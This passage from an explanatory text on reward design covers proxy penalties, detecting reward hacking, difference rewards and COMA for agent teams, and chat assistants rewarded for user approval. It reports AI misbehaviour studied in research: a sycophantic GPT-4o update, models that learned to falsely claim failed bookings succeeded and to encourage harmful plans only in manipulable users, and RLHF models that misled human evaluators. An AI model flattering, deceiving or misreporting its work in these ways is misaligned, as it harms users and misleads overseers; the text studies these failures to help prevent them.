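| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
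| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than the reference policy in every task. The penalty on situations and actions beat the reference policy in all four tasks where it applied. The improvement was most striking in the diabetes simulation, where penalties on actions alone did not help. In the Covid simulation, the penalty on situations and actions closed only about a tenth of the gap to training on the true reward. The language-model task is only weak evidence that χ² works better than KL, because the difference between them was smaller than the spread among the KL runs.

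The method would probably perform somewhat worse in real use than these results suggest. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer who needs a proxy cannot see the true reward to choose that strength. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on situations worked over a wider range of strengths. The formula also requires the correlation *r*, which someone has to estimate by judging the true quality of a sample of ordinary behaviour.

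The guarantee also covers only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. Staying close to ordinary driving keeps the agent from parking on the ramp, but also from discovering a much better way to merge. MONA has a similar drawback. This may be acceptable when the reference policy is already decent, but may be a serious problem when the designer wants the agent to find something new.

### Detecting a shortcut after training

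A designer can also train on the proxy and check the result. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that flag bad policies by how far their actions differ from those of a trusted policy, one that people had found acceptable. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ran from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Detection is difficult partly because an agent may act differently from the trusted policy when the agent's policy is better.

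Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report better results from a combination of six detectors. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes from 15 simulations. The detectors flagged 81.7% of the episodes that the experts had labelled as hacking, and 78.4% of all flagged episodes had that label. However, two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, which is often unavailable outside a simulation. Some of the simulations were also built to provoke hacking, and false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags where hacking is rarer.

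Another kind of test changes the evaluator and leaves the agent's behaviour alone. If an agent has improved the traffic, its advantage should remain when the designer replaces average speed with average journey time. In the invented traffic example, the smooth merge beats the clumsy one on both measures, while the parked car wins on speed and loses badly on time. The Chicago retests and the separate exams in Kenya used the same principle. Such a test misses any shortcut that the new evaluator also rewards. For example, measuring the average speed of only the cars on the highway, instead of all the cars, would make parking on the ramp look even better.

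### Should designers limit capability?

If more capable agents find worse shortcuts, a designer might do better with a less capable one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue this formally in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider objectives that reward only outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*. These are attractive because a designer could, for example, reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

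Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of two cases. In the first, a robot acts without any information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world roughly as good as it was. In the second, a robot far more capable than any human pursues a randomly chosen objective. It might rearrange the world to suit that objective, with results that almost nobody would want.

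Marklund and colleagues then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to lead to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Pan and colleagues' findings are consistent with this in the five cases where larger networks did worse. Greater capability does not always hurt, as the Riverraid agents that flew better and scored higher show, but agents in a small game are very different from the ones Marklund and colleagues have in mind.

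Several of their assumptions are open to dispute. The agent in the model knows its environment and chooses the optimal policy for its objective, while real training produces policies that are only fairly good at raising the reward. The objective also never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that regular revision can prevent the damage if the designer can still revise the objective and the agent does not move too fast. A very capable agent might break both conditions, so this objection is strongest for systems of moderate ability.

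Designers can also base rewards on more than outcomes, as in MONA or the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. But both restrict what the agent can achieve, so in practice they may amount to limiting its capability.

A designer who accepts the argument still has to find the right limit on capability. In the traffic simulation, the networks behaved well up to a certain size and then began parking their cars, with little warning. A designer who raised capability step by step and watched for a decline might therefore notice the limit only after passing it.

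## Teams of learning agents that share one score

Designers often train several programs as a team and give them one score, because the desired outcome, such as a day's deliveries, depends on all of them. Each program then only partly controls its reward, and most of the noise in that reward comes from its teammates.

Suppose 100 agents each add 0 or 1 to a shared total, and the designer wants to maximize the total. Early in training, all the agents choose at random. One agent's choice changes the total by only 1, while the combined contribution of the other 99 has a variance of 99 × 0.25, or 24.75 (a standard deviation of about 5). By the formula used earlier for the delivery robots, an agent needs about 390 trials of each choice to detect that 1 is better than 0. In a team of 1,000, it would need about 3,900.

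The designer could instead reward each agent for its own contribution. That works here because the contributions add up, but it can leave the team with a much lower score than it could achieve when agents get in each other's way. Suppose ten delivery robots each choose between a main road and a side road. A robot on the side road delivers 2 parcels an hour. If *n* robots take the main road, each of them delivers 10 − *n* parcels an hour.

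| Robots on the main road | Parcels for each of them | Team total | Last robot's own gain from joining | Team's gain when it joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 35 | +5 | +3 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | +4 | +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | +3 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | +2 | −3 |
| 7 | 3 | 27 | +1 | −5 |

The team delivers the most parcels, 36 an hour, with four robots on the main road. Robots rewarded for their own parcels keep joining the road until there are seven on it, and the team's deliveries fall to 27 an hour.

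### Subtracting the score without the agent

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a reward that avoids both problems. The *difference reward* is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if this agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. If G(a) is the team's score when the agent takes action *a*, and *c* is the default action, then

D(a) = G(a) − G(c)

with everyone else's actions the same in both terms. If the agent switches from *a* to *a′*, its reward changes by

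D(a′) − D(a) = [G(a′) − G(c)] − [G(a) − G(c)] = G(a′) − G(a)

So a switch that raises the agent's reward raises the team's score by the same amount.

If the default in the 100-agent example is to add 0, the other 99 contributions appear in both terms and cancel. The agent's reward therefore equals what it added, and one trial of each choice is enough. If the default in the road example is the side road, the difference reward for taking the main road is the last column of the table, and a fifth robot has no reason to join.

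*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward *factored* if the whole system benefits whenever the reward rises, and *learnable* if an agent can easily work out how to raise it. A designer wants both properties here. The shared score is factored but hard to learn from in a large team. A robot's own parcel count is easy to learn from, but it can rise without benefiting the whole system.

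The proof holds for any default action, but the choice affects how much noise remains. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, comparing the agent's action with its average action makes the reward about as learnable as any difference reward can be, while removing the agent altogether is easier to calculate and still usually much better than the shared score.

The proof holds the other agents' actions fixed, so it does not cover cases where several agents must change at once. Suppose two robots must both lift a crate to move it. If neither is lifting, neither would earn anything by starting alone, so both may go on doing nothing. The difference reward accurately measures what each agent adds given what the others are doing, but it does not help agents discover such joint changes.

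### Simulated air traffic

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested difference rewards in FACET, a NASA simulator of American airspace. They placed an agent at each of several *fixes*, the ground locations that make up a flight plan. Each agent chose how many miles apart aircraft had to stay when approaching its fix. A larger gap reduced crowding further along the route but delayed the aircraft behind.

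The team's score was the sum of a penalty for delay and a penalty for congestion. The congestion penalty grew exponentially once a sector held more aircraft than its official capacity. In the harder of two tests, 200 aircraft passed through one bottleneck and 100 through another. Each agent kept a table of how well each spacing between aircraft had scored. It chose a random spacing a quarter of the time and the best-scoring one otherwise.

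With 20 agents, computing an exact difference reward took 21 simulations in every round of learning, one of what happened and one for each agent's default action. To reduce the computation, Tumer and Agogino also tried an estimate. Each agent recorded the average number of aircraft in each sector whenever it had chosen a given spacing, used those averages to adjust the actual counts, and applied the known penalty formula to the result. The table shows the average score in 30 trials, where a score closer to zero is better.

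| Method | Simulations | Rounds of learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of many random policies | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |
| Shared score | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |

The estimated reward cut the penalty by 44% compared with the shared score, using the same number of simulations. The exact reward did slightly better but needed 21 times as many simulations. The estimates were poor early in training and helped only later. In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let agents hold departures and reroute aircraft, and difference rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with the shared score.

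The difference reward cannot correct a badly chosen team score, because it is aligned with that score and so also rewards any shortcut that raises it. When Tumer and Agogino removed the penalty for delay, agents under every method learned to require such large gaps that they blocked all traffic, which brought the congestion penalty to zero.

### Learning what the alternatives would have scored

Many tasks have no simulator that a designer can rerun with one action changed. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method called COMA. It trains a *critic*, a model that predicts the team's future score from the situation and everyone's actions. To judge one agent's action, COMA changes only that action in the critic's input and compares the predictions.

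Suppose a soldier in a video game attacks 50% of the time, moves 30% and stands still 20%. With its teammates' actions fixed, the critic predicts a score of 12 if it attacks, 8 if it moves and 3 if it stands still. The baseline is 9, the average of these predictions weighted by how often the soldier takes each action. Subtracting the baseline from each prediction gives attacking a credit of +3, moving −1 and standing still −6, so training makes attacking more likely.

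Subtracting this baseline makes training less noisy, and Foerster and colleagues prove that it does not change the average direction of training. The baseline gives every action the same push up or down. Because the actions' probabilities must add up to 1, they cannot all rise or fall together, so the pushes cancel on average.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested its method, COMA, on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate program controlling each unit. During training the critic could use information about the whole battlefield, but each unit could act only on what was within its firing range. All the units shared a reward based on damage done and received, with extra points for killing opponents and winning. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

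| Team | Hand-written rule | Critics that see only one unit's view (better of two) | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | Shared critic, COMA baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the baseline, because the ordinary baseline predicts for the whole team's situation without separating out one unit's action. Win rates were 4 to 10 points higher with COMA's baseline in all four battles, though the difference exceeded the margin of error only for the wraiths. Sharing the critic contributed more to the improvement than the baseline did. With the mixed team, COMA still lost more often than a simple rule of running forward and attacking one enemy at a time.

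COMA also depends on an accurate critic. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the error acts as extra reward for taking that action. An exact simulation would avoid this error.

### Removing reward that no action affects

Chance in the environment can hide an agent's contribution just as teammates can. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car learning the quickest route to work, where the journey time depends mostly on other drivers. In their main application, a mobile phone network, a program sets the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band. Its reward falls as the share of users with low bandwidth rises, and that share depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which the program does not control.

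They call a condition *exogenous* if the agent's actions do not affect how it changes. If *x* stands for the exogenous conditions, *e* for everything else and *a* for the action, they assume that the reward splits into two parts:

reward = R₁(x) + R₂(e, x, a)

Every policy receives the same amount of R₁ on average, so removing R₁ lowers every policy's average score by the same amount. The best policy for R₂ alone is therefore also the best policy for the full reward. R₂ can still depend on *x*, for example if a setting helps more when the network is crowded, and removing R₁ does not remove that kind of noise.

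The method first collects data under the full reward. It then looks for combinations of conditions that the actions do not seem to influence, fits a regression that predicts the reward from those conditions, and trains the program on the part of the reward that the regression does not explain. In a simulation built from five days of records from 105 network cells, a program trained on this new reward finished learning in 165 steps. A program trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

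Removing the exogenous part of the reward can also slow learning. The variance of the full reward is the sum of the two parts' variances plus twice their covariance, so when the parts tend to move in opposite directions, the exogenous part cancels some of the noise in the other. Dietterich and colleagues built a test in which the exogenous part had a variance of 0.235 and twice the covariance was −0.388. Removing that part raised the reward's variance by 0.153, and a program given the exact split learned more slowly, as they had predicted.

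A poor regression does little harm, because subtracting any function of exogenous conditions, which the program cannot affect, leaves the best policy unchanged. Misjudging which conditions are exogenous is more serious. The method tests for linear relationships, so it may miss other kinds of influence, and it can detect only influence the program had while collecting the data. A more capable program might later learn to affect something that had looked like chance.

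Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove that when a learner knows which conditions are exogenous, the main part of the reward it loses during learning depends only on the number of those conditions, not on the size of the whole problem. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence.

### Judging an action in hindsight

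The baselines so far use information available when the agent acts, but some luck can be seen only afterwards. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a girl, Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and wins the game for them. A simple learning rule would reinforce all of Alice's mistakes because her team won.

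Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and Alice's team wins 90% of its games when her teammate Megan is strong and 10% when Megan is weak. Before the game, Alice considers both equally likely, so her expected score is 0 and a win earns her actions a credit of +1. If she knows after the game that Megan is strong, the expected score is 0.8 and the win earns a credit of only 0.2. Using this hindsight lowers the variance of the credit from 1 to 0.36.

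Mesnard and colleagues prove that if a hindsight baseline uses only information that is independent of the agent's action, it leaves the average direction of training unchanged and never makes the credit noisier. The baseline can include Megan's skill, which Alice did not cause, but not whether Megan scored, since she may have scored from Alice's pass and Alice would then lose credit for the goal. In some tasks a designer knows which later information is safe to use, but in others the system has to learn what to extract from later events, under a constraint that keeps out information about its own actions.

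*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits the whole final result into skill and luck by forecasting it before and after each action. The change in the forecast when the agent chooses an action is skill, and the change when the environment responds is luck. In an invented example, a delivery robot is forecast at dawn to deliver 50 parcels that day.

| Event | Forecast or result | Skill | Luck |
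|---|---|---|---|
| The robot picks a good route | 54 | +4 | |
| A road closes | 44 | | −10 |
| The robot reorders its stops | 47 | +3 | |
| More customers than usual are at home | 52 | | +5 |

The robot finished 2 parcels above the first forecast because skill added 7 and luck subtracted 5. The columns always add up to the difference between the result and the first forecast, because each event's effect is measured from the forecast made after the previous event. If the forecasts are accurate, luck averages zero after any action, so rewarding only skill does not change which policy is best.

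Accurate forecasts are a strong assumption. If fast driving causes punctures but the forecasts ignore this, every puncture counts as bad luck and the robot has no reason to slow down. In a team, the split also counts teammates' actions as luck unless the forecasts account for them.

Long tasks make this kind of credit harder to assign because an early choice may matter only much later. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests this with a 100-step task in which an early choice leads to one of two branches. On one branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss soon determines the reward, whatever the agent does. The first branch gives about twice the average reward if the agent ends it correctly, but agents trained with methods that cannot carry credit back over so many steps learn to choose the coin toss. When heavy noise was added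 to the rewards, the paper's method did better than all the others because it compares an action with its alternative under the same noise, so the noise cancels.

### When the agent can move the baseline

All these methods need a baseline that the agent's action does not change. Suppose the courier firm rewards its delivery program for the share of parcels delivered minus the share of customers at home that day. The firm treats the share at home as luck, but the program can influence it by sending messages to customers.

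| Policy | Delivered | Customers at home | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no messages | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Tells customers when the robot is coming | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Gives the wrong time and leaves some parcels with neighbours | 35% | 20% | +15 |

The useful messages get no reward because they raise the baseline as much as they raise deliveries. The misleading ones get the most because they lower the baseline by more than they lower deliveries. The firm can avoid this by calculating each street's usual share from records made before the program started, and subtracting that instead. If the firm kept updating those records, the program could lower its future baselines by sending customers out today.

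Difference rewards have a similar weakness when an agent acts more than once. Suppose a robot can either keep the key to a shared van in the morning or leave it on a hook for the others. If it leaves the key, the team delivers 100 parcels, or 90 if the robot does nothing in the afternoon. If it keeps the key, the team delivers 95, or only 40 if the robot does nothing in the afternoon, because nobody else can use the van. A difference reward that replaces only the robot's afternoon actions with doing nothing is 10 for leaving the key and 55 for keeping it. A robot that learns from the whole day's reward will therefore keep the key and make the team depend on it, even though the team delivers fewer parcels.

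Tumer and Agogino's definition avoids this by replacing everything the agent affected. If the default robot leaves the key on the hook and does nothing all day, the team delivers 90 in both cases, and the difference rewards become 10 for sharing and 5 for keeping. COMA avoids it by using each baseline only to evaluate the action taken at that moment, so the robot's afternoon baseline isn't used to evaluate what it did with the key in the morning.

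### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers sometimes add to a reward instead of subtracting from it. A robot rewarded only for reaching the customer may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so a designer might add a point for every block it moves closer. But if the robot loses nothing by moving away, it can go back and forth forever, earning a point on each forward step.

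Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every situation *s* a value Φ(s), called its *potential*, and for each move from *s* to *s′* adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to rewards one step later. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance in blocks, the robot earns 1 for each block closer and loses 1 for each block further away. Going back and forth adds up to nothing. The boat in CoastRunners could not have profited from circling if its extra points had taken this form.

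The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel. Over three moves, with γ equal to 1, they add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Only the potentials of the first and last situations affect the total reward. If the designer gives every ending a potential of zero, each policy's total changes by −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. With γ below 1, the middle terms still cancel after discounting.

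Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Removing exogenous reward is safe because it relies on knowing that no action affects the conditions in question.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning methods, these extra rewards have the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how much each action is worth. A good potential therefore speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither removes distortion.

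### Applying this to teams of language models

Developers of language models already use a simple baseline. To train the reasoning model described earlier, DeepSeek had it write several answers to the same question, then subtracted their average score from each answer's score. This removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which the model does not control.

When several models produce an answer together, the same baseline, here the team's average score, doesn't show how much each model contributed. If a team of five scores above its average, every message in that attempt receives the same positive credit, including one containing a mistake that a teammate had to correct.

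A difference reward would separate the models' contributions, but it takes much more computation. Teammates respond to each other's messages, so after replacing one model's messages with a default, the designer has to rerun the rest of the conversation. With eight attempts and five models, that adds 40 runs to the original eight. If the default is a blank message and the other models stall when they receive it, even a useless message will appear valuable, so an ordinary message from an earlier version of the model may be a fairer default.

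A critic like COMA's would avoid most of the extra runs, but it would have to predict the team's score from text. A model could learn to write messages that the critic overrates. For example, a confident summary of what teammates had already found might raise the predicted score without helping the team. To check for this, the designer could rerun a random sample of conversations with the critic's highest-rated messages removed and see whether the team's results get worse.

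## Chat assistants rewarded for users' approval

Developers train chat assistants largely on people's judgments, and people, like learned critics, can overrate a confident summary. Developers want the assistant to give users a lasting benefit, such as a correct tax return or a sensible decision about a job. They seldom see whether it does, so they record whether someone liked the answer.

The assistant only partly controls whether the user benefits. A user may ignore good advice, leave out an important fact, or follow the advice and have bad luck, and the outcome may not be known for months. The user's rating usually comes within minutes. Good advice can raise it, but so can a warm tone, greater length, confidence and flattery, all of which the assistant fully controls. In the two-action model's terms, *k* is often small and *s* is large. Researchers call the resulting tendency to tell people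 what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

### From a rating to a reward

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People first compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores any answer, to predict those choices. In the standard version, if the answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

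1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's score as the reward, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting point.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: the true reward, such as whether an answer is correct; the reward that hurried people give; and the reward model's prediction of what people would give. The second is a proxy for the first, and the third is a proxy for the second. The reward model adds its own errors and also copies the raters' weaknesses. If raters trust answers that contain statistics, the reward model will learn to score statistics highly, whether or not they are real.

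Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost nothing to collect and reflect what keeps customers happy, so companies have good commercial reasons to use them.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, its chatbot with 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

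OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

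A modest change in the weights could do this. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Frank answers win until the weight on users' ratings passes one third. After that, training pushes towards flattery.

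OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update based on their reaction. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it.

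This account is the best evidence available about a real product, but it comes from the product's maker, OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat it as a reason to block a release.

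### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when user ratings are the main reward. They started with a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the small model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

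In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users could not see the tool, and they gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings if it agreed. The chatbot learned to encourage them. Such harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

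Most people in therapy would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some users manipulable. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background text contained a cue that did not mention gullibility.

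In an invented example, the 2% of users who are manipulable rate frank advice 0.3 and encouragement 1, while the other 98% rate them 0.8 and 0.2. Training on these ratings favours encouraging the manipulable users and giving the others frank advice.

| Policy | Manipulable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.216 |
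| Encourages only manipulable users | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.804 |

The third policy has the highest average reward, but it is only 0.014 above that of frank advice. A developer who watched the average would see a slight improvement, and a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing no manipulable users.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change either, as the therapy model trained with 2% manipulable users scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away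 from making them, which is harder to detect.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them manipulable. The results therefore show what training can do if manipulable users exist and leave recognisable cues, but not how common such users are. A model has less opportunity to manipulate paid raters, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

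### Human evaluators who became worse at judging

Wen and colleagues looked for such tricks in answers judged by real people. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

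The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on careful judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests evaluators tend to write. The table shows percentages before and after RLHF. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both times.

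| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers became barely more correct. With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, kept its arguments consistent and wrote programs that were harder to read.

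Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the other models misleading, at least on these tasks.

The evaluators were judging difficult material under time pressure, and both models were small. People with more time or expertise might do better. But the experiment is stronger evidence than the simulations, because nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception and the models misled real people.

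### How much do the 2026 models flatter?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy in three ways: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image in personal and moral dilemmas. A model could do well on one measure and badly on another.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports the most general recent result. Every model it tested gave more considerations for a user's position than against it, and on average flattered and agreed with users. Newer models were not clearly better. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but chance could explain the increase (p = 0.136). Whether sycophancy harms users is less certain, since even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices.

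*The Granularity Gap* (2026), which tested Google's Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, also found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. Prompts seeking praise produced much more sycophancy than unethical proposals did. A simple system-level safeguard cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, so at least some of the problem seems easy to reduce.

Anthropic reports a small improvement in its models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites the company's automated audit, which scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, over about 4,000 investigations each. These figures come from the developer and use a different scale from the Gemini study, so they cannot be used to rank the two companies' models. A low average also does not rule out the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues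 found.

### Tracing the incentive on a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* helps a designer find such incentives before training. It is a set of points joined by arrows. One point is the system's action, one or more are rewards, and the rest are conditions in the world. An arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second.

Suppose an assistant recommends a news article each morning and earns a reward for every click. Today's article affects today's clicks directly. It also affects the user's opinions, which influence what the user will click on tomorrow. The diagram has two routes from the action to a reward:

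- today's article → today's clicks
- today's article → user's opinions → tomorrow's clicks

The second route gives the assistant what *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions, meaning that changing them is a way of earning reward. The incentive exists if the best policy's expected reward can change when the opinions are set to what they would have been after some other article and everything else is left alone.

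The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through the condition to a reward. A designer can check this without knowing any of the numbers. But the test shows only that the incentive is possible, not how large it is or whether training will lead the agent to act on it.

When a chat assistant is rewarded for users' approval, its answer affects the rating through the user's beliefs (answer → user's beliefs → rating). Developers can't avoid this, because people have to read an answer before they rate it. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, uses diagrams like this to examine two common remedies. The first is to give the rater an AI helper that points out errors. This may make deception harder, but the answer still affects the rating through the rater's beliefs, and the assistant gains a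 reason to deceive the helper too. The second is to penalise the assistant for changing the user's preferences. This gives it a reason to stop the user from developing new interests, since these would also count as a change.

### Leaving one route out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an action only for effects that do not pass through the condition the designer wants to protect. Let U(a, Z) be the reward when the system takes action *a* and the protected condition is *Z*. An ordinary system maximises U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is what the condition becomes after action *a*. With a *path-specific objective*, the system maximises

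U(a, Z_c)

where Z_c is what the condition would have become after a default action *c*. The difference reward for teams also relied on a default action, but there it replaced everything that the agent had affected.

In the news example, suppose an angry article gets slightly fewer clicks today but makes the user more interested in angry articles tomorrow. The default is an informative article. All the numbers are invented.

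| Today's article | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Clicks tomorrow with default opinions | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Angry | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The ordinary reward favours the angry article, while the path-specific reward favours the informative one. Under the path-specific reward, the assistant has no incentive either to change the user's opinions or to keep them fixed. If the user takes up gardening for reasons unrelated to the assistant, it can start recommending gardening articles.

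This method requires the designer to know a good deal:

- *What to protect.* The designer has to separate conditions that the system may use from those it may not. In their recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build loyalty through good service.
- *What would have happened otherwise.* The designer needs a causal model to estimate Z_c. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot supply it, so the designer has to add assumptions or use a simulator.
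- *A sensible default.* This can be a trusted policy, a rule for how preferences normally change, or simply the preferences at the start.
- *Whether side effects are harmless.* The system may still change the protected condition by accident.

The last requirement was a problem in their test, a simulation in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

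Like manipulation, a chat assistant's good advice works by changing the user's beliefs, for example by convincing them that a lump needs a doctor's attention. A reward that excluded every effect through the user's beliefs would therefore exclude most of the assistant's value. The designer would need to separate informing from manipulating, and the diagram does not help with that.

### Rating advice after seeing where it led

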